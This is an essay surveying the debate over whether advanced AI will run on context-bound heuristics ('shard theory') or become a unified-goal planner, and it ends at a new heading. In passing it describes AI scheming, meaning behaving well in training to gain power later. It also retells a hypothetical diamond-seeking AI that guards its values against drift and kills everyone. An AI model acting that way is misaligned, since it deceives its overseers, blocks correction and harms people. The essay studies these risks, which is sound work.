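# Can advanced AI be built from heuristics and context-bound drives, without a unified goal?

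## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers disagree about what kind of system a very capable artificial intelligence will be. Some expect a large collection of learned abilities and drives, with the drives active only in certain situations. Others expect a single planner that predicts the results of its actions and pursues one set of goals in every situation. Filan (2023) described these alternatives as "a mishmash of contextually activated desires" and "ruthless coherent utility optimization" when introducing an interview with Quintin Pope, who studies how AI systems acquire values.

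The answer affects forecasts of both capability and danger. If collections of learned rules can't take AI past some level of capability, development will either stall there or produce a different kind of system. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that a system that ranks all outcomes on one scale usually has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage over those outcomes. A system that pushes towards an outcome only in some circumstances won't necessarily take every opportunity to bring it about.

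Three positions recur in the debate. The *heuristics picture* is that capability can keep rising through accumulated heuristics, skills and situational drives, without a unified goal governing them. Its best-known version is shard theory, which treats values as "shards". *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (CHAI, 2022) defines shards as contextually activated influences on decisions, formed by past reinforcement. The *unified-planner picture* is that high capability requires a general planner, which ends up serving unified goals. The *stall view* is that present systems are collections of heuristics and will therefore stop short of general intelligence.

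### Terms

A *heuristic* is a learned rule or computation that works well in the situations that shaped it and does not derive its output from a general procedure. A driver who brakes on seeing red lights ahead is using one. Beren (2022) similarly distinguishes, in machine learning terms, between "amortised" behaviour, which reuses answers cached during training, and direct optimisation, which computes an answer afresh.

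*Skill*, a looser word, means a learned ability to do one kind of task, whatever computation produces it. A network that multiplies four-digit numbers has that skill whether it matches patterns or carries out long multiplication, so a list of a system's skills does not show how it works inside.

A *context-bound drive* is a tendency to steer towards some outcome only in certain situations. Carlsmith's *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* gives the example of someone who has no desire for cookies until they see the jar. A *planner* is a procedure that chooses actions, including ones that training never reinforced, by predicting and comparing their outcomes. For example, curiosity is a drive in people, but *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a mind without the feeling that investigates oddities as a deliberate policy because past investigations have been useful.

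A *unified goal* is one stable ranking of outcomes that governs a system's choices in every context. The ranking may include many valued things. In a 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejected the assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" (quoted in *On the adolescence of technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong). His objection is to the assumption of monomania, and it leaves open whether a model could have a broad ranking that includes friendship, money and tidy code.

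*Coherence* is the degree to which a system's choices across contexts and times serve the same ends. Perfect utility maximisation means always taking the action that scores best on one fixed scale, given one's beliefs. This is computationally intractable and every physical system falls short of it, so coherence has to be a matter of degree. Grace imagines a spectrum with a thermostat at one end and, far along it, a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees.

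A *ceiling*, finally, is a level of competence that adding more heuristics cannot pass. Diminishing returns mean that each gain takes more heuristics than the one before, which does not by itself imply a ceiling. If successive doublings of a system's stock of heuristics cut its error rate from 20% to 10%, 5% and 2.5%, returns diminish but there is no ceiling short of perfection. If the errors instead run 20%, 14%, 11%, 9.5%, with the distance to 8% halving each time, the system has a ceiling at 92% success. Both curves flatten, so flattening alone is poor evidence of a ceiling.

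### How training shapes a network

Neither side thinks that engineers program a goal into the system directly. A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn inputs into outputs. In pretraining, a language model receives stretches of text and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next fragment more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of writing. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the algorithm changes the weights so that the choices behind high scores become more likely in similar situations. Both procedures strengthen whatever internal computations produced good outputs, without specifying what those computations must be.

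*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) describes a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations active at that moment, such as one that grabs rubbish when it appears near the centre of the camera image. The press does not by itself make the robot want button-presses. Turner remarks that if the training room had blue walls, it would be just as reasonable to expect the robot to end up seeking blue walls.

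Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, without a built-in model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The argument also doesn't settle whether a network will have a unified goal, since a network that does not pursue reward may still come to pursue something else, such as clean floors, with great consistency and a good deal of planning. In a passage that Lockwood excerpts, Amodei writes that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from human text, and that later training is believed to select among these more than it builds a new goal. If he is right, pretraining gives a model a set of drives before it receives its first reward.

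### Two robots in one house

Suppose training has left a household robot with three rules. If a toy is on the floor, the robot puts it in the toy box. If a dirty cup is on a table, the robot carries it to the kitchen sink. If its battery is low, the robot drives to the charger, whatever else is going on.

A second robot has a map of the house, a model of what its actions do, and the single goal of having everything clean and in its place by evening. It has no rule about cups. It considers different sequences of actions, predicts the state of the house after each, and carries out the one with the best predicted result. Its plans include charging because it can't put the cups away with a flat battery.

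The two machines behave alike in the rooms where the rules developed. Both put toys in the box, take cups to the sink, and recharge when they need to, so a visitor could watch them for a week without learning which is which.

Then the family moves. In the new kitchen the sink is full of paintbrushes soaking in solvent, and a wet towel lies on the stairs. The first robot drops the cup into the solvent because its rule's condition is met, and drives past the towel because no rule mentions towels. The second robot predicts that the solvent would ruin the cup, so it puts the cup in the dishwasher. It also hangs up the towel, although nobody rewarded it for either action. Grace describes a system much like the first robot, built from a huge number of if-then reflexes, and thinks it could tidy a house reliably. She would not expect it to find strange new ways to make a house tidy, or to seek tidiness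 reliably in unfamiliar situations.

The planner's advantage depends on its model. If the model contains nothing about solvent, the second robot ruins the cup as well. Planning also takes a lot of computation. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100 million possible eight-step plans. Carlsmith makes a similar point about people, that a bond trader with the right rules of thumb will often beat one who reasons explicitly about every trade, even though the same rules would fail in crypto.

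The obvious way to fix the first robot is to add rules, and how many it needs depends on how the features of a situation combine. Three yes-or-no features (toy on the floor, cup on the table, battery low) give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations, and three rules with a priority order cover all eight. Each additional feature doubles the number of situations, so ten features give 1,024 and thirty give more than a billion, too many for any robot to meet in training.

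But the number of situations is not the number of rules. If each of twenty features calls for its own response whatever the others are doing, twenty rules will do. If the right response depends on two features at a time, there are 190 pairs with four settings each, so 760 rules are enough. With three at a time the figure is 9,120. Only when the right action depends on all twenty features at once, in no pattern that a rule can exploit, does the robot need an entry for each of the million situations. Chess comes closer to that bad case: its rules fit on a page, while the best move can depend on the whole board. In such places a planner gains most, since consequences are easy to compute and good responses are hard to list. How much of the world resembles chess and how much resembles the cups is a large part of what the two sides disagree about. (Networks also carry what they learn over to similar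 situations, so a literal count of rules makes heuristics look worse than they are.)

For a week, nobody could tell the robots apart, which points to a problem with the word "goal". *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines attempts to find goals by watching behaviour and by probing a model's internal states, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Even if this is right, cases like the cup and the solvent remain testable, because one can predict what a system will do in a new kitchen, and check the prediction, without first settling whether it "really" has a goal.

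### Competence and motivation

The two robots differ in two ways that people often conflate when they argue about AI. The *competence claim* is that heuristics are enough for high capability. The *motivation claim* is that no unified goal forms. Either can be true without the other, as two more robots show.

If we gave the robot with rules thousands more, keeping only those that make the house tidier, it would still predict nothing and compare nothing. Yet its choices would consistently serve one end in every room the rules cover. If such rules could be extended far enough, the competence claim would be true of a system that behaved, for practical purposes, as if it had a unified goal. A strict reader could fairly object that a goal should survive the move to a new house, whereas this robot's choices are consistent only where its rules apply.

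The planner could have three drives instead of one goal. It would plan for the child's amusement when the child is in the room, for tidiness when the house is empty, and for quiet at night. In the afternoon it might spread plastic bricks over the floor to amuse the child, then spend an hour in the evening picking them up to make the house tidy. It can invent a game nobody has taught it, so it is still a planner in the full sense, but no single ranking governs what it does throughout the day.

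One could also describe this as a single goal, "amusement when the child is present, tidiness when not". The robot's choice of games can show which description fits. A robot with a unified goal that includes tidiness in the evening would consider it in the afternoon too, and would sometimes choose a game with fewer pieces. A robot with context-bound drives would not choose a game for that reason, because tidiness has no influence on its choices while the child is there.

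The two claims therefore need different evidence. Proof that a network plans counts against the view that it relies only on heuristics, but not against the motivation claim. The motivation claim is supported if a network's choices conflict from one context to the next, though such conflict is little evidence of how capable the network can become. Shard theory has versions with and without planning. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* separates the idea that shards push directly for actions from the more speculative idea that they bid for plans using a shared model of the world.

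The distinction may be less clear in an actual network. Carlsmith contrasts "clean" goal-directedness, in which a goal is stored separately from the machinery that pursues it, with a "messy" kind that emerges from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires. In the messy case, ability and motive can be hard to separate. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for work on a factory farm, an animal-rights advocate who wants to give the wages to charity and a man who enjoys the tasks. The advocate will probably do the job worse, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals. On this account, people have a general ability to reason through unfamiliar tasks but still spend much of their lives acting almost automatically.

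### One intelligence or many

The competence claim is related to a long-running debate in psychology about whether the *g* factor, the common element in people's scores on different mental tests, reflects one real capacity or is a useful statistical artefact. Howard Gardner rejected the idea of a single capacity in his theory of multiple intelligences (1983). Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace the same division through present-day AI. The people they call realists hold that intelligence is one universal computational process, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. A well-known formal measure of this kind, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gives an agent a single score, the weighted sum of its performance in every possible environment.

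Pluralists deny all of this, and their examples come largely from animals. A desert ant finds its way home by keeping track of the distances and directions it has travelled. This works very well on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks matter more. Realists think the ant and a human navigator use different approximations to solve the same problem, optimal path planning. Pluralists think that shared problem exists only in the analyst's description. Oldenburg and colleagues find the same split over AI's scaling laws, which describe how models improve smoothly as they get larger. Realists interpret these laws as evidence of convergence on a universal algorithm, while pluralists interpret them as successful optimisation for the benchmarks that people chose. Many researchers hold views somewhere in between.

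Realism is a poor match for the unified-planner picture, and pluralism is a poor match for the heuristics picture. Oldenburg and colleagues associate realism with the expectation that advanced systems will develop coherent goals, but this infers motivation from competence, and the planner with three drives shows that the inference needs its own argument. Thoroughgoing pluralism denies that there is a common standard for comparing systems. Without one, the heuristics picture's claim that capability will keep rising has no clear meaning.

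## The case that advanced AI can run on heuristics and context-bound drives

Shard theory began as an account of people. *Shard Theory*, a series of online essays by Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), treats humans as a largely untapped source of evidence about how a general intelligence gets its values. The argument for applying the theory to AI relies on a similarity between brains and language models that Pope described on AXRP, Filan's podcast. A brain learns mostly by predicting its next sensory input, much as a language model learns by predicting text, and in both a fairly small amount of reinforcement then directs the resulting abilities. Genes set the brain's starting structure and a few hardwired circuits, but Pope thinks they carry little information about behaviour. On this view, people have to learn nearly everything they come to want.

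### How a baby comes to want juice

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby learning to drink from a juice pouch. At first the baby has no plan for getting juice. It happens to get some into its mouth, the sugar sets off a hardwired reward, and the brain strengthens whatever computations were running just before. After enough repetitions, the baby reflexively grabs any juice pouch in front of it and drinks. The reflex isn't triggered when the pouch is out of sight.

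Meanwhile the baby's brain is learning to predict what it will see and hear, which gives it a rough model of the room, including the parts behind the baby. Suppose this model includes a juice pouch behind the baby, and the baby happens to turn around. The baby sees the pouch, the old reflex fires, and reward follows. This time the reward also strengthens the tendency to turn around when the model includes juice behind the baby. The heuristic now responds to what the baby believes about the room as well as to what it sees.

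Planning grows out of the same process. To predict what it will see next, the brain has to predict the effects of its own movements, so it can already do most of what planning requires. The baby only needs to add a rule such as "if this movement will bring a pouch into view, make it", which reward strengthens whenever it works. This rule is a crude planner because it chooses an action by its predicted outcome.

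The baby acquires other drives in the same way. CHAI describes a person whose friend smiles at them. The smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Eventually two drives will conflict. A baby that turns towards the juice, then back to a friendly adult, then back to the juice, gets neither, so reward works against dithering. The brain has to settle on one plan, and Pope and Turner describe this process as *bidding*. Each active shard pushes for plans like those that led to its kind of reward in the past, and may push against others.

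Their description is verbal, but one simple way to write it down is as a sum over shards:

score of a plan in a context = (activation of shard 1 in that context × its bid for the plan) + (activation of shard 2 × its bid) + …

Suppose the juice shard's bid for fetching juice is 3, the company shard's bid for staying with the adult is 2, and each bid is multiplied by its shard's activation. In the kitchen both activations are 1, so juice wins by 3 to 2. In the living room, where the baby has rarely had juice, the juice shard's activation is only 0.2, so company wins by 2 to 0.6. If the activations were the same in every room, the sum would give one fixed ranking of plans, and the baby would have a unified goal that combined juice and company. The motivation claim therefore depends entirely on activations that vary with the situation.

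The baby does plan, but in the theory, planning is a tool that its shards use, with no ranking of outcomes of its own. In LawrenceC's summary, a shard by default does no planning or search and just executes strategies learned through reinforcement. If remembering juice has tended to produce plans for fetching it, the juice shard will learn to bring up that memory at opportune moments. If the baby has never tried this, the shard is no more likely to try it than any other random action.

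Pope adds that values affect both which plans come to mind and how a person then compares them. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building thinks first of firefighters carrying her out. They probably don't consider having the building explode and throw her body clear, although that would also get her out. Filan objected that much of what comes to mind does so because it is familiar or easy, which has little to do with values. Pope agreed that the line is blurry and said that what we call values are mostly the parts of our planning that we and the people around us endorse. He would expect people to accept a pill that made them better at one programming language than another, but to refuse one that made them worse people.

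If Pope is right about this, the unified-planner picture's important assumption that an AI searches all sequences of actions impartially and picks the best looks doubtful. A planner that considers only the options its heuristics suggest may never come across the strange plans that worry people most. But this protection depends on which options the heuristics suggest. A system that searches much longer than a person, or is rewarded for unusual solutions, will consider stranger plans.

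### Simple learning, complex data

The account so far covers motivation. Pope addresses competence in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, his 2023 response to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Pope thinks powerful cognition comes mostly from simple learning processes applied to complex data.

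Pope's main evidence is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Researchers developed it for language, but with almost no changes it also learns to recognise images, process audio and navigate games. Vision and language models differ mostly in their data. Pope also lists eleven more elaborate ideas researchers have tried, including networks that edit their own weights and learned optimisers that optimise themselves, and says most of them don't work very well. People fit this pattern too. The main difference between a human brain and those of other primates is probably scale, and a person who meets something unfamiliar can read a book about it, ask someone or run an experiment, which Pope regards as reprogramming yourself by changing your own training data.

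Pope therefore predicted that capability would rise smoothly, though not necessarily slowly, and that systems would have odd gaps. In 2023 GPT-4 could beat most people on a range of hard exams but couldn't reliably count the words in a sentence. Pope expected transformative or dangerous systems to be worse than humans at some things, and he did not expect a sudden jump from mixed ability to superiority at everything.

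The argument is better evidence about where capability comes from than about what form it takes. A simple learning process applied to complex data could produce a million heuristics, but it could just as well produce a general planner if planning helps predict the data or earn reward. Human learning, Pope's own comparison, is an example, since it produces people who can plan deliberately. Smooth progress doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because a general planner inside a network could improve gradually and a collection of heuristics could suddenly pass some practical threshold.

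The economist Robin Hanson made an older version of the case in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky about whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into the design of minds to matter most. Hanson thought capability is mostly content, meaning a huge stock of knowledge and methods in which no single piece makes much difference. On that view, progress comes from adding and sharing content, and there is no key insight for one project to find first.

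Later developments don't clearly favour either Hanson or Yudkowsky. Language models depend on enormous amounts of human writing, as Hanson would expect, but they learn from it through a simple general procedure, without anyone entering the content by hand. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side, because in 2017 it reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. But Go is a favourable case for him because, like chess, it suits a planner. Hanson's claim is more plausible in medicine or law, where being good at the job depends heavily on knowing many particular things.

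### Getting past the teacher

Turner argues that a network trained on human data can outperform the people it imitated. In this account, imitation gives the network a large set of human subroutines, and reinforcement learning can then take it past the human level by changing how much weight each one gets.

The comparison is with simple linear rules, which add up a few numbers with fixed weights. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that such rules often predict better than experts do. Suppose a loan officer gives sensible weights to applicants' income and debts, but the weather, her lunch and the applicant's tie also affect her judgements. If these irrelevant things cause half the variation in her judgements, the correlation between her judgements and the score that her own weights imply is only about 0.71 (the square root of one half). A rule that copies her weights and ignores everything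 else matches that score exactly, so it predicts better than she does with no extra information. Reinforcement can also correct the weights, because it responds to whether borrowers repaid.

This explains how a student could surpass a teacher at tasks whose parts the teacher can already do, but not where new parts come from. Turner's 2022 essay *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* addresses that question through a detailed story about training a robot to care about diamonds. He says that he made up many of the details and that he thinks language models are a more likely route to general AI than the one in the story.

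The robot first learns to predict text and images, then imitates people, and then gets reward for reaching diamonds. Early on, this strengthens a rule like "if there is a diamond nearby, approach it". Its trainers then set it harder tasks, each with a diamond at the end. When the robot solves a new maze, the reward strengthens the existing diamond shard and may also create a new one for solving mazes. Over many tasks, the rules begin to feed into one another. Turner imagines a later rule that detects a particular emotional state in a nearby person, then searches four steps deep for ways to please them, and stops after fifteen time steps.

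That rule is hard to classify because its trigger is a narrow heuristic but its action is to plan. A system with thousands of such rules would plan often, but each plan would be short and serve whatever triggered it. This is probably the most convincing form of the competence claim, because it requires only that local searches, started and stopped by learned rules, can add up to high capability, not that heuristics can replace search everywhere. Turner's story makes this seem possible, but a story can't establish that it scales.

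### No slot for a goal

Nora Belrose and Pope stated the motivation claim most sharply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). The paper disputes an argument that a trained AI will probably scheme, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later. According to that argument, scheming is likely because many more possible goals would lead an AI to scheme than to behave honestly.

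Belrose and Pope object that this treats a network as if it had a slot for a goal, which training fills with one item from a long list. They see no reason to expect such a component. In their view, a network contains many learned computations that together produce its behaviour, and describing it as having "goals" is a way to summarise and predict that behaviour. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask which goal ended up in the slot.

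Pope had earlier said on AXRP that GPT-4 does not have the goal of minimising its prediction error, even though its training minimised that error. He also doubted that any method exists for aligning an AI to an arbitrary goal. Yudkowsky's standard example of a narrow goal is to copy a strawberry down to the level of its cells, and to do nothing else. Pope had replied that no upbringing produces a person whose values revolve around copying a strawberry. He wrote that in deep learning, a tendency is generally easier to instil when more data demonstrates it. There are a great many examples of people being helpful, doing research or acting on ordinary human values, but almost none of people duplicating strawberries.

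He also argues that the minds we are likely to build fall within a small region of all possible minds. One piece of evidence is an experiment that trained an image classifier by moving its nearly 30 million parameters along only 40 directions. Because the method found those directions by first observing an ordinary training run, the result shows only that a run stays within a small region that can be identified by observing one. The experiment doesn't show that every run on every kind of data ends up near human values, as reassurance about AI would require.

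The objection to goal slots seems right about how networks work, and it removes one argument that an AI will have a unified goal, but others remain. The household robot with thousands of tidying rules also had no goal slot, yet its rules all promoted the same outcome.

### Counting utility functions

A 2026 essay on contextual utility functions goes further, and argues that context-bound drives are what we should expect by default. A utility function is a rule that gives every state of the world a score. In the usual notation it is U: S → ℝ, where S is the set of states and ℝ the real numbers. The essay's author replaces it with

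U: S × C → ℝ

where C is the set of contexts. The score of a state now depends on the situation in which the agent evaluates it. The ordinary case is the special one in which context makes no difference, so that U(s, c) = U(s) for every c.

The author calls an ordinary agent monomaniacal. Yudkowsky has often said that a superintelligence is equally dangerous whether it wants only paperclips or a hundred different things. The author accepts this and distinguishes agents by whether their scores stay the same from one context to the next, not by how many things they want.

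Suppose there are three states, four contexts, and two possible scores, good and bad. An ordinary utility function assigns one score to each state, so there are 2³ = 8 such functions. A contextual one assigns a score to each of the twelve combinations of state and context, so there are 2¹² = 4,096. Only 8 of those 4,096, or one in 512, ignore the context. With realistic numbers of states and contexts, the fraction is practically zero. The author concludes that a network with random initial weights almost certainly starts with context-dependent preferences, and that this is a strong bias for training to overcome.

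Training may not favour a unified goal over context-bound drives. Imagine two agents that learn to travel from A through B and C to D. The first wants to be at D the whole time and works out the route. The second wants to be at B when it is at A, at C when it is at B, and at D when it is at C. They take identical steps, so selecting for success on this task can't favour the first over the second. Outside training, they might behave completely differently. The author infers that a superintelligence would be unlikely to keep to one plan against humanity, because carrying out the plan would make the world less and less like anything the AI met in training, and the AI's goals would change along the way.

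Belrose and Pope have pointed out that the counting argument wrongly treats all functions that fit the training data as equally likely. For example, a network might have to learn the right yes-or-no answer for each of the 1,048,576 situations that twenty yes-or-no features can produce. If it trains on 10,000 of them, 1,038,576 remain unseen, so 2^1,038,576 functions fit the training data perfectly. Exactly one of these is right everywhere, and nearly all the others do no better than chance on new cases. If training were equally likely to produce any of them, learning from examples would be hopeless. Networks routinely do well on cases they haven't seen because training strongly favours some kinds of functions over others.

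This reply, which Belrose and Pope used against an argument for doom, works just as well against an argument for reassurance. In nearly all of the 4,096 functions above, preferences change with context in no particular pattern. An agent with such preferences would have trouble with even simple tasks, such as crossing a room. Any competent agent, with or without shards, belongs to a tiny minority of the functions, so the size of the majority is weak evidence about that agent.

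The example of the two travellers is more convincing, because it shows that training for success doesn't always favour a constant goal. But all of the second traveller's changes of mind are helpful. Training does discourage changes of mind that reduce reward, which is why Pope and Turner's baby stops dithering between the juice and the adult. How much unity training produces should therefore depend on how often a system's drives interfere with each other during training, and we can't work that out from the counting argument.

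Turner distrusts arguments that go from "training selects for X" to "the AI will be X" without giving a mechanism. In the discussion under LawrenceC's summary, he imagines a glitch that would give AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, a million points for performing 300 precise actions in order. Training in some sense "selects for" high reward, but AlphaStar would almost never find this sequence by chance, so training would not reinforce it. Others replied that systems trained on a game's score do usually keep scoring well from new starting positions, so what training selects for is some evidence of what a system will do. Turner accepted a version of this. He gave a chance of around 2 to 5% that agents end up deciding *primarily* on the basis of something close to reward, and about 60% that reward has at least some direct influence on their decisions.

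His demand for a mechanism applies both to people who say that training selects for coherent planners and to people who say that it leaves drives bound to their contexts. Each group has to explain how training changes the weights to produce that result. The example of the baby and the juice is an attempt to explain this for context-bound drives.

### Two complaints about the theory

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has written about how values become more systematic, complained that shard theory is hardly a theory at all. Many machine-learning researchers, especially sceptics, already assume that a network is just a set of heuristics, and Ngo thinks shard theory mostly renames that assumption. He thinks its proponents are so keen to rebut the idea of a perfect utility maximiser that they neglect the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. He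 prefers to think of heuristics as combining into larger and larger units, each more goal-directed than the ones it is made from. For example, a person's ordinary concern for others can develop into a strict utilitarianism that overrides the feelings it came from.

Turner replied that the usual assumption is about a collection of shallow statistical functions. Shards connect and build on one another, and shard theory is about how intelligence develops from them. He added that he had written about how agents emerge, citing the diamond story.

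Daniel Kokotajlo, who is best known for forecasting AI progress, was more sympathetic. He considered shard theory better than both the "bag of heuristics" and the ideal maximiser, but thought it didn't explain how simple rules like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" become shards that have beliefs and negotiate with each other. Everyone already suspected that AI would begin as a crude bag of heuristics and might end as a formidable agent, and the open question was what happens in between. Kokotajlo objected that shard theory moves this question inside the AI's mind without answering it.

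In reply, Turner cited the passage about the baby, in which reflexes connect to a world model and become a rudimentary planner. He agreed that a substantial gap remained and said he had been working on pseudocode for how a mind made of shards might plan and reflect. He later wrote that he had got stuck and burned out before getting past the introductory material, partly because he felt he wasn't getting his intuitions across. He turned instead to experiments to check whether real networks form several situational shards at all.

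Ngo is too harsh about the early part of the story. The account of the baby's development is more than a label, because it predicts that a drive is strongest in situations resembling those where reward built it, and researchers can check this in a trained network. Kokotajlo's complaint is harder to answer and matters more here. The steps from reflex to crude planner are fairly clear, but the story omits the steps from there to something that could run a research programme. A limit on heuristics, if there is one, would show up in those missing steps.

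### Where Turner's story ends

Turner's diamond story ends with the AI adopting a unified goal, so shard theory may not describe a permanent alternative to one. By the last stage, the AI has shards for diamonds, power, reward, games and, weakly, human approval. It understands its own training and takes steps to stop its values from drifting. It also notices that its shards interfere with one another. For example, it sometimes goes to look at a nearby diamond and misses a brief chance to acquire a hundred others far away. It could fetch the hundred first and look at the nearby one afterwards, satisfying every shard at least as well. This gives all the shards a reason to change how the AI makes decisions. Turner calls the outcome a values handshake, and it leaves the AI with a stable utility function that applies in every context.

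He has said much the same outside the story. Asked whether an agent made of shards would eventually become something like a utility maximiser, he answered that a wide range of them would. He thinks this claim is weaker than it sounds, because the shards would choose the utility function to serve what they already cared about and would reject any function whose results looked bad to them in advance. They also wouldn't put much effort into being consistent in bizarre situations they never expected to meet. He considers it extremely hard and unnatural for a mind to settle on maximising one simple quantity, such as diamonds.

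So Turner rejects the single-minded pursuit of one thing, but he allows for a unified goal with many parts. He therefore disagrees with the unified-planner picture much less than the slogans on either side suggest. The remaining disagreement is over how capable a system can become before its shards settle into a final ranking, and how much of its early training survives in that ranking. Nate Soares, a close colleague of Yudkowsky's, puts much more weight on this reflective stage and expects less of the early training to survive it. The person who questioned Turner also wondered whether the shards might choose badly, or whether competition might force AIs to become maximisers before they were ready.

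Pope and Turner are optimistic by the standards of the field, but they still take the risk seriously. In 2023, Pope estimated the chance of doom at about 5%. In an exchange from the GPT-4 period, Turner gave a 5 to 15% chance of a huge catastrophe on the current course and said he was quite worried.

Heuristics and shards alone don't justify even that much optimism. In the diamond story, the AI kills everyone on its way to making diamonds, which Turner allows because he is only testing whether training can instil a chosen value. Reassurance has to come from further premises, such as Pope's claim that we can largely decide which drives form. Yudkowsky's example of values going astray is that evolution shaped us for an environment without ice cream, yet we ended up loving it. Pope replies that people come to love ice cream by eating it and getting a reward each time, and that the preference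 wouldn't form without the reward. He concludes that we shouldn't reward AI systems for doing bad things. He admits that this isn't easy, especially when the reward comes from another learned model whose exact workings nobody knows.

Turner's premises are more about institutions and how people use AI. He expects companies and governments to deal with problems as they arise, and he expects the lessons to carry over to the next generation of systems. He also expects models to remain tools until someone builds them into agents, so dangerous agency would come from the software around a model rather than from a secret plan inside it. His opponent in the exchange thinks nobody is entitled to such confidence. He argues that until researchers have a general intelligence to study, or a formal theory of one, both sides are extrapolating from examples that may not apply, one from humans and the other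 from language models.

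## The case that heuristics give way to general planning and unified goals

Turner's diamond story ends with an AI whose shards have agreed on a single ranking of outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect hard tasks to push any sufficiently capable system towards an ending like that, and they doubt that much of its early training will survive. Their arguments, together with those of Thane Ruthenis, a researcher who shares much of their outlook, fit into four steps:

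1. Hard new tasks need sequences of actions that training never reinforced.
2. Finding such sequences takes a planner.
3. The planner comes to override the context-bound drives around it.
4. What remains behaves as if it had a unified goal.

The first two steps are about competence and the last two are about motivation. The list is a reconstruction. In notes to his 2021 written debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one of his arguments as the main one, because he chooses which to make based on what the other person doubts.

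### Where rules run out

In that debate, Ngo suggested that following rules might be as natural for a mind as pursuing outcomes. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. He answered that reality is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. Someone who has the goal and understands the situation can work out that behaviour when it's needed, whereas a rulebook has to contain it in advance. Yudkowsky thought a rulebook that really worked would be too big to exist.

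Hard tasks need new sequences of actions, but so do easy ones. A job with twenty steps and a hundred possible actions at each has 10⁴⁰ possible sequences, and training can't have reinforced more than a tiny fraction of them. But a new sequence can come from old responses, each triggered by the result of the one before. People, for example, say sentences nobody has said before, mostly using familiar words and grammar.

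Heuristics have trouble with steps that are useful only for what they make possible later. Yudkowsky's example is that no animal makes itself iron claws. It would have to find ore, burn wood into charcoal and build a clay furnace, and none of this would help it until the claws were finished. Reinforcement therefore wouldn't strengthen the earlier steps, unless some of them happened to be useful for other reasons.

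### Why training might find a planner

Even if a planner would help, training still has to produce one. Yudkowsky argued that difficult problems contain many subproblems, and that the easy way to solve them all is with patterns that overlap and work together, so training will often find these shared patterns before it finds a separate solution for every subproblem. He compared this to training an AI to drive red cars, which would need no training on blue cars because the skills required are very close. Similarly, evolution selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the resulting brains could also do physics and build nuclear power plants, though they were never selected for that.

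Ngo thought the human case was special because of the "genomic bottleneck". Genes pass on very little of what parents know, so every child has to learn about the world again, and evolution favoured brains that are good at learning new things. A network's weights retain what it learned in training, so it is under less pressure to become a general learner. Yudkowsky agreed that the bottleneck made people better at novel tasks. When Ngo later used it to argue that AI might not repeat the path from handaxes to power plants, they moved on without settling the point. The bottleneck weakens the analogy with evolution, but a developer can restore some of the pressure by training a network on tasks that its stored knowledge doesn't cover.

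Both men also noted that ignorance can make abilities seem either more or less separable than they are. Yudkowsky said people who don't know what mathematics and manipulation have in common will overestimate how easily the two can be separated. Ngo replied that people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that any mind that sees must also hear.

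Yudkowsky calls what planners do *consequentialism*, but he also applies the word to cats, which he says do little explicit search. When a cat misses a mouse, small adjustments occur all over its brain, and the next time it looks up the adjusted patterns. These all push towards catching the mouse because past failures shaped them. He thinks people work partly like this too, but also search explicitly, which is part of why people have spaceships and cats don't. His account of the cat is consistent with shard theory, so some of the dispute is about how much explicit search high capability requires.

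When Ngo summarised Yudkowsky as saying that an AI "will need to be able to" search in a general way, Yudkowsky objected that very little is necessary across all possible designs. His claim was about what methods like today's would find first. He thought that a shallow system with a huge memory and a deep search might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. Among the more plausible miracles that could save us, he listed the possibility that a huge number of shallow patterns might together form a system that can engineer nanoscale machines without learning to think about people. This is close to the heuristics picture, and he considered it unlikely but not impossible.

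Past forecasts give some reason to discount confident estimates of how much generality a task needs. Ngo notes in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that AIs have met several of the field's grand challenges, such as chess, with far less generality than people had expected. Yudkowsky made a related error. He argued in 2008 that AI would race ahead by improving itself, but by 2021 he said that capabilities had scaled a long way without self-improvement, so perhaps he had missed something. In another conversation, he and Ngo discussed whether a similar surprise could undermine the argument about planning. Yudkowsky replied that consequentialism is a very different idea from self-improvement, and a much simpler one. That distinction is fair, but people could still be wrong about which tasks require consequentialism.

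### General intelligence as a threshold

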